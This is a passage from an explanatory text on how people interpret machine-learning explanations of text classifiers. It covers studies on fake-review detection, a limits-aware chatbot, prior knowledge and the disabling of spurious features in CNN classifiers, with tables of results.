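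All nine participants tried to work out from the curves which features had contributed most to the current score. One assumed that the feature with the steepest curve had mattered most. The curves show how the score responds to hypothetical changes, but they do not measure how much each feature contributed to the applicant's score. A second explanation that did measure those contributions often failed to correct people. Some used it to confirm what they had already concluded, and others ignored it.

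The researchers then built a chatbot that compares each question with a description of what the current explanation can and cannot show. If the explanation cannot answer the question, the chatbot points this out, gives the reason and presents another that can. They tested it with 316 people, who saw either the curves or a chart of how much each feature contributed to the score. One group had no chatbot, another had a version that only pointed out the limits, and a third had the full version.

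Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants, without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Explanation and type of question | No chatbot | Limits only | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution chart, unanswerable | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
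| Contribution chart, answerable | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

People who had used the chatbot seem to have learned something about the explanations, because their scores on the answerable questions rose. Those scores would have fallen if people had only learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. Even with the full version, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

The experiment did not involve text, but people can make similar mistakes with lists of words. A reader who sees "also" in an explanation of one speech may conclude that Moderates in general use the word more, or that a speaker could sound less like a Moderate by avoiding it. A LIME score for that speech supports neither conclusion about people. A useful correction would explain this and show how often each party uses the word.

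### Detecting fake reviews with a classifier's help

The studies of reviews and credit scores asked people about an explanation or the features in it. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, measured whether explanations help people make their own decisions. Their participants had to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones in a dataset that Ott and colleagues had collected. A linear classifier trained on 80 percent of the reviews correctly classified about 87 percent of the rest.

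Each group had 80 online workers, who each judged whether 20 reviews were real or fake after seeing three examples with answers. One group saw only the reviews. Other groups saw the ten words with the largest weights highlighted, either in one colour or in a heat map shaded by weight. The highlighting did not show whether a word was evidence for a real review or a fake one. Others saw the classifier's answer, alone or with other information.

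| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Classifier's answer | 61.9% |
| Classifier's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Classifier's answer and heat map | 72.5% |
| Classifier's answer and its accuracy of 87% | 74.6% |
| Classifier alone | 87% |

Highlights without the classifier's answer raised accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. Even this gain may have come from the three examples. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" in a fake example and looked for the same pattern elsewhere. Without such an example, a reader who sees "my" highlighted cannot know which answer the word supports.

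Most of the larger gain came from following the classifier. People with its answer and a heat map agreed with it 78.7 percent of the time. If they had agreed equally often whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would have been

   0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213 = 71.2 percent

This is 1.3 points below their actual score of 72.5 percent, so following the classifier without noticing its mistakes would account for about 20 of the 21 points they gained over people who saw only the review. The same figures imply that they followed it about 79 percent of the time when it was right and 74 percent when it was wrong. Lai and Tan did not find this difference statistically significant.

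Meaningless highlights also made people follow the classifier more. When the heat map marked random words, people agreed with the classifier 73.4 percent of the time. Judging from their accuracy, people who saw only the classifier's answer agreed with it about 66 percent of the time, assuming they too could not tell when it was wrong. By this estimate, more than half of the heat map's effect on agreement came from the presence of highlights, whichever words they marked. The real heat map had a reliably larger effect than the random one, so some people probably got useful information from it.

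Statements about accuracy had a similar effect. People followed the classifier more when the researchers claimed it was only 50 percent accurate than when they gave no figure. When the researchers added that it was "correct 5 out of 10 times", people agreed with it about as often as they did without a figure.

Lai and Tan suggested teaching people about the features before they start the task. In a follow-up, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), Lai, Liu and Tan tested such tutorials on hotel reviews and found that they improved people's accuracy. As Qu and colleagues point out, the explanations of why words such as "Chicago" suggest a review is deceptive came from rules written by hand, so someone first had to understand the feature well enough to explain it.

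### Knowledge the reader needs

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues that explanations help only if people combine them with what they already believe about the task. Without such beliefs, an explanation can help people understand how a model decides, but it cannot help them find the right answer or recognise when the model is wrong.

Suppose a classifier labels a hotel review fake and the explanation highlights a detailed description of the bathroom. A reader who knows that real guests tend to describe their rooms has reason to suspect a mistake. If the explanation highlights the word "also", the same reader has no relevant belief and can only follow the classifier or ignore it. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which beliefs an explanation depends on and measure whether people have them.

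Lai and Tan contrast object recognition, in which models learn to imitate something people do well, with tasks such as detecting deception, in which people do badly and a model may find patterns they don't know about. People who know the answer can use an explanation to check the model. But if the model may have found patterns that are new to them, they first have to learn something from the explanation, and their surprise at a feature is poor evidence against using it.

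People are good at judging the sentiment of a review. After Qu and colleagues showed participants the phrases around a word, the participants could use what they knew about shopping to make sense of it. When classifying parliamentary speeches, a political scientist can use what she knows to check a feature like "lower taxes" but not one like "also".

### Letting people switch features off

If people can judge features, developers can let them correct a model directly. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni tried this in *FIND* (2020) with convolutional neural networks, an older type of text classifier that detects short phrases. Each network had 30 features, each responding to phrases of two, three or four words. The researchers displayed the phrases that activated a feature as a word cloud, with larger type for phrases that activated it more strongly.

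Ten online workers then chose the class that the cloud suggested, or answered that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the class the network used the feature for, the researchers disabled it. They did this by adding a mask Q to the network's final step:

   p = softmax( (W ⊙ Q) f + b )

Here f contains the values of the 30 features, W contains their weights for each class, and b contains a constant for each class. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Q has the same shape as W and starts as all ones, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Setting a feature's column in Q to zero removes that feature's influence. The researchers then retrained the remaining weights in this final step.

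A network trained to tell online discussions of Christianity from discussions of atheism learned to associate names such as Keith and Gregg with atheism. These names were useless on web pages about the same subjects. Disabling about 14 of the network's 30 features lowered F1 on the original discussions from 0.853 to 0.828, but raised it on the web pages from 0.731 to 0.799.

People's judgement was less reliable in other experiments. Disabling the ten features that people rated worst slightly lowered the performance of a network that sorted product reviews by category, so even those features contained some useful information. The workers' choices made a network for detecting abusive language more biased against texts about women. Many of its features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers had kept them because abuse was relevant to the task.

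### Artefact or real signal

The rule for disabling features could also remove a word like "problems". Most people who saw the word alone would call it negative, but the classifier used it as evidence of praise. Qu and colleagues had evidence that their unintuitive words improved accuracy on new reviews. People would probably keep the feature if a word cloud showed them "without any problems", so they need to see enough context before they decide.

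Context may not help with function words. Most people would presumably say that "also" could suggest either the Social Democrats or the Moderates, so the rule would disable it. The rule would disable every other function word too, whether it was an artefact or a real signal. A better procedure would use people's doubts only to choose which features to test on shifted data.

Whether disabling an unintuitive feature helps can depend on where the classifier will be used. In a network trained on clothing reviews, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found a feature that responded to phrases such as "my 3 year old", which often appeared in positive reviews. The pattern is real, because parents do write such reviews, but it is of little use for reviews of music or restaurants. Disabling this feature and five others improved the network's average F1 on reviews from other sources.

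The religion classifier shows how to weigh the gain against the loss. Editing it cost 2.5 points of F1 on the original source and gained 6.8 points on the new one. If a share q of future texts comes from the new source, and F1 is treated as a simple average across sources, editing is worthwhile when

   6.8q > 2.5(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 27 percent.

Accuracy does not always show whether a feature should be disabled. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also trained networks to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies. The networks used gender and often misclassified female surgeons and male nurses. After the workers had disabled about 11 features, the gender gap in how often the networks mistook surgeons for nurses fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the gap for the opposite mistake fell from 0.338 to 0.149. One annotator then applied a stricter rule, disabling every feature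 whose main phrases contained gendered words. This reduced the bias further, but F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.933. Gender would help predict occupation in any new collection where most nurses are women, so relying only on a test with such data would have favoured keeping those features.
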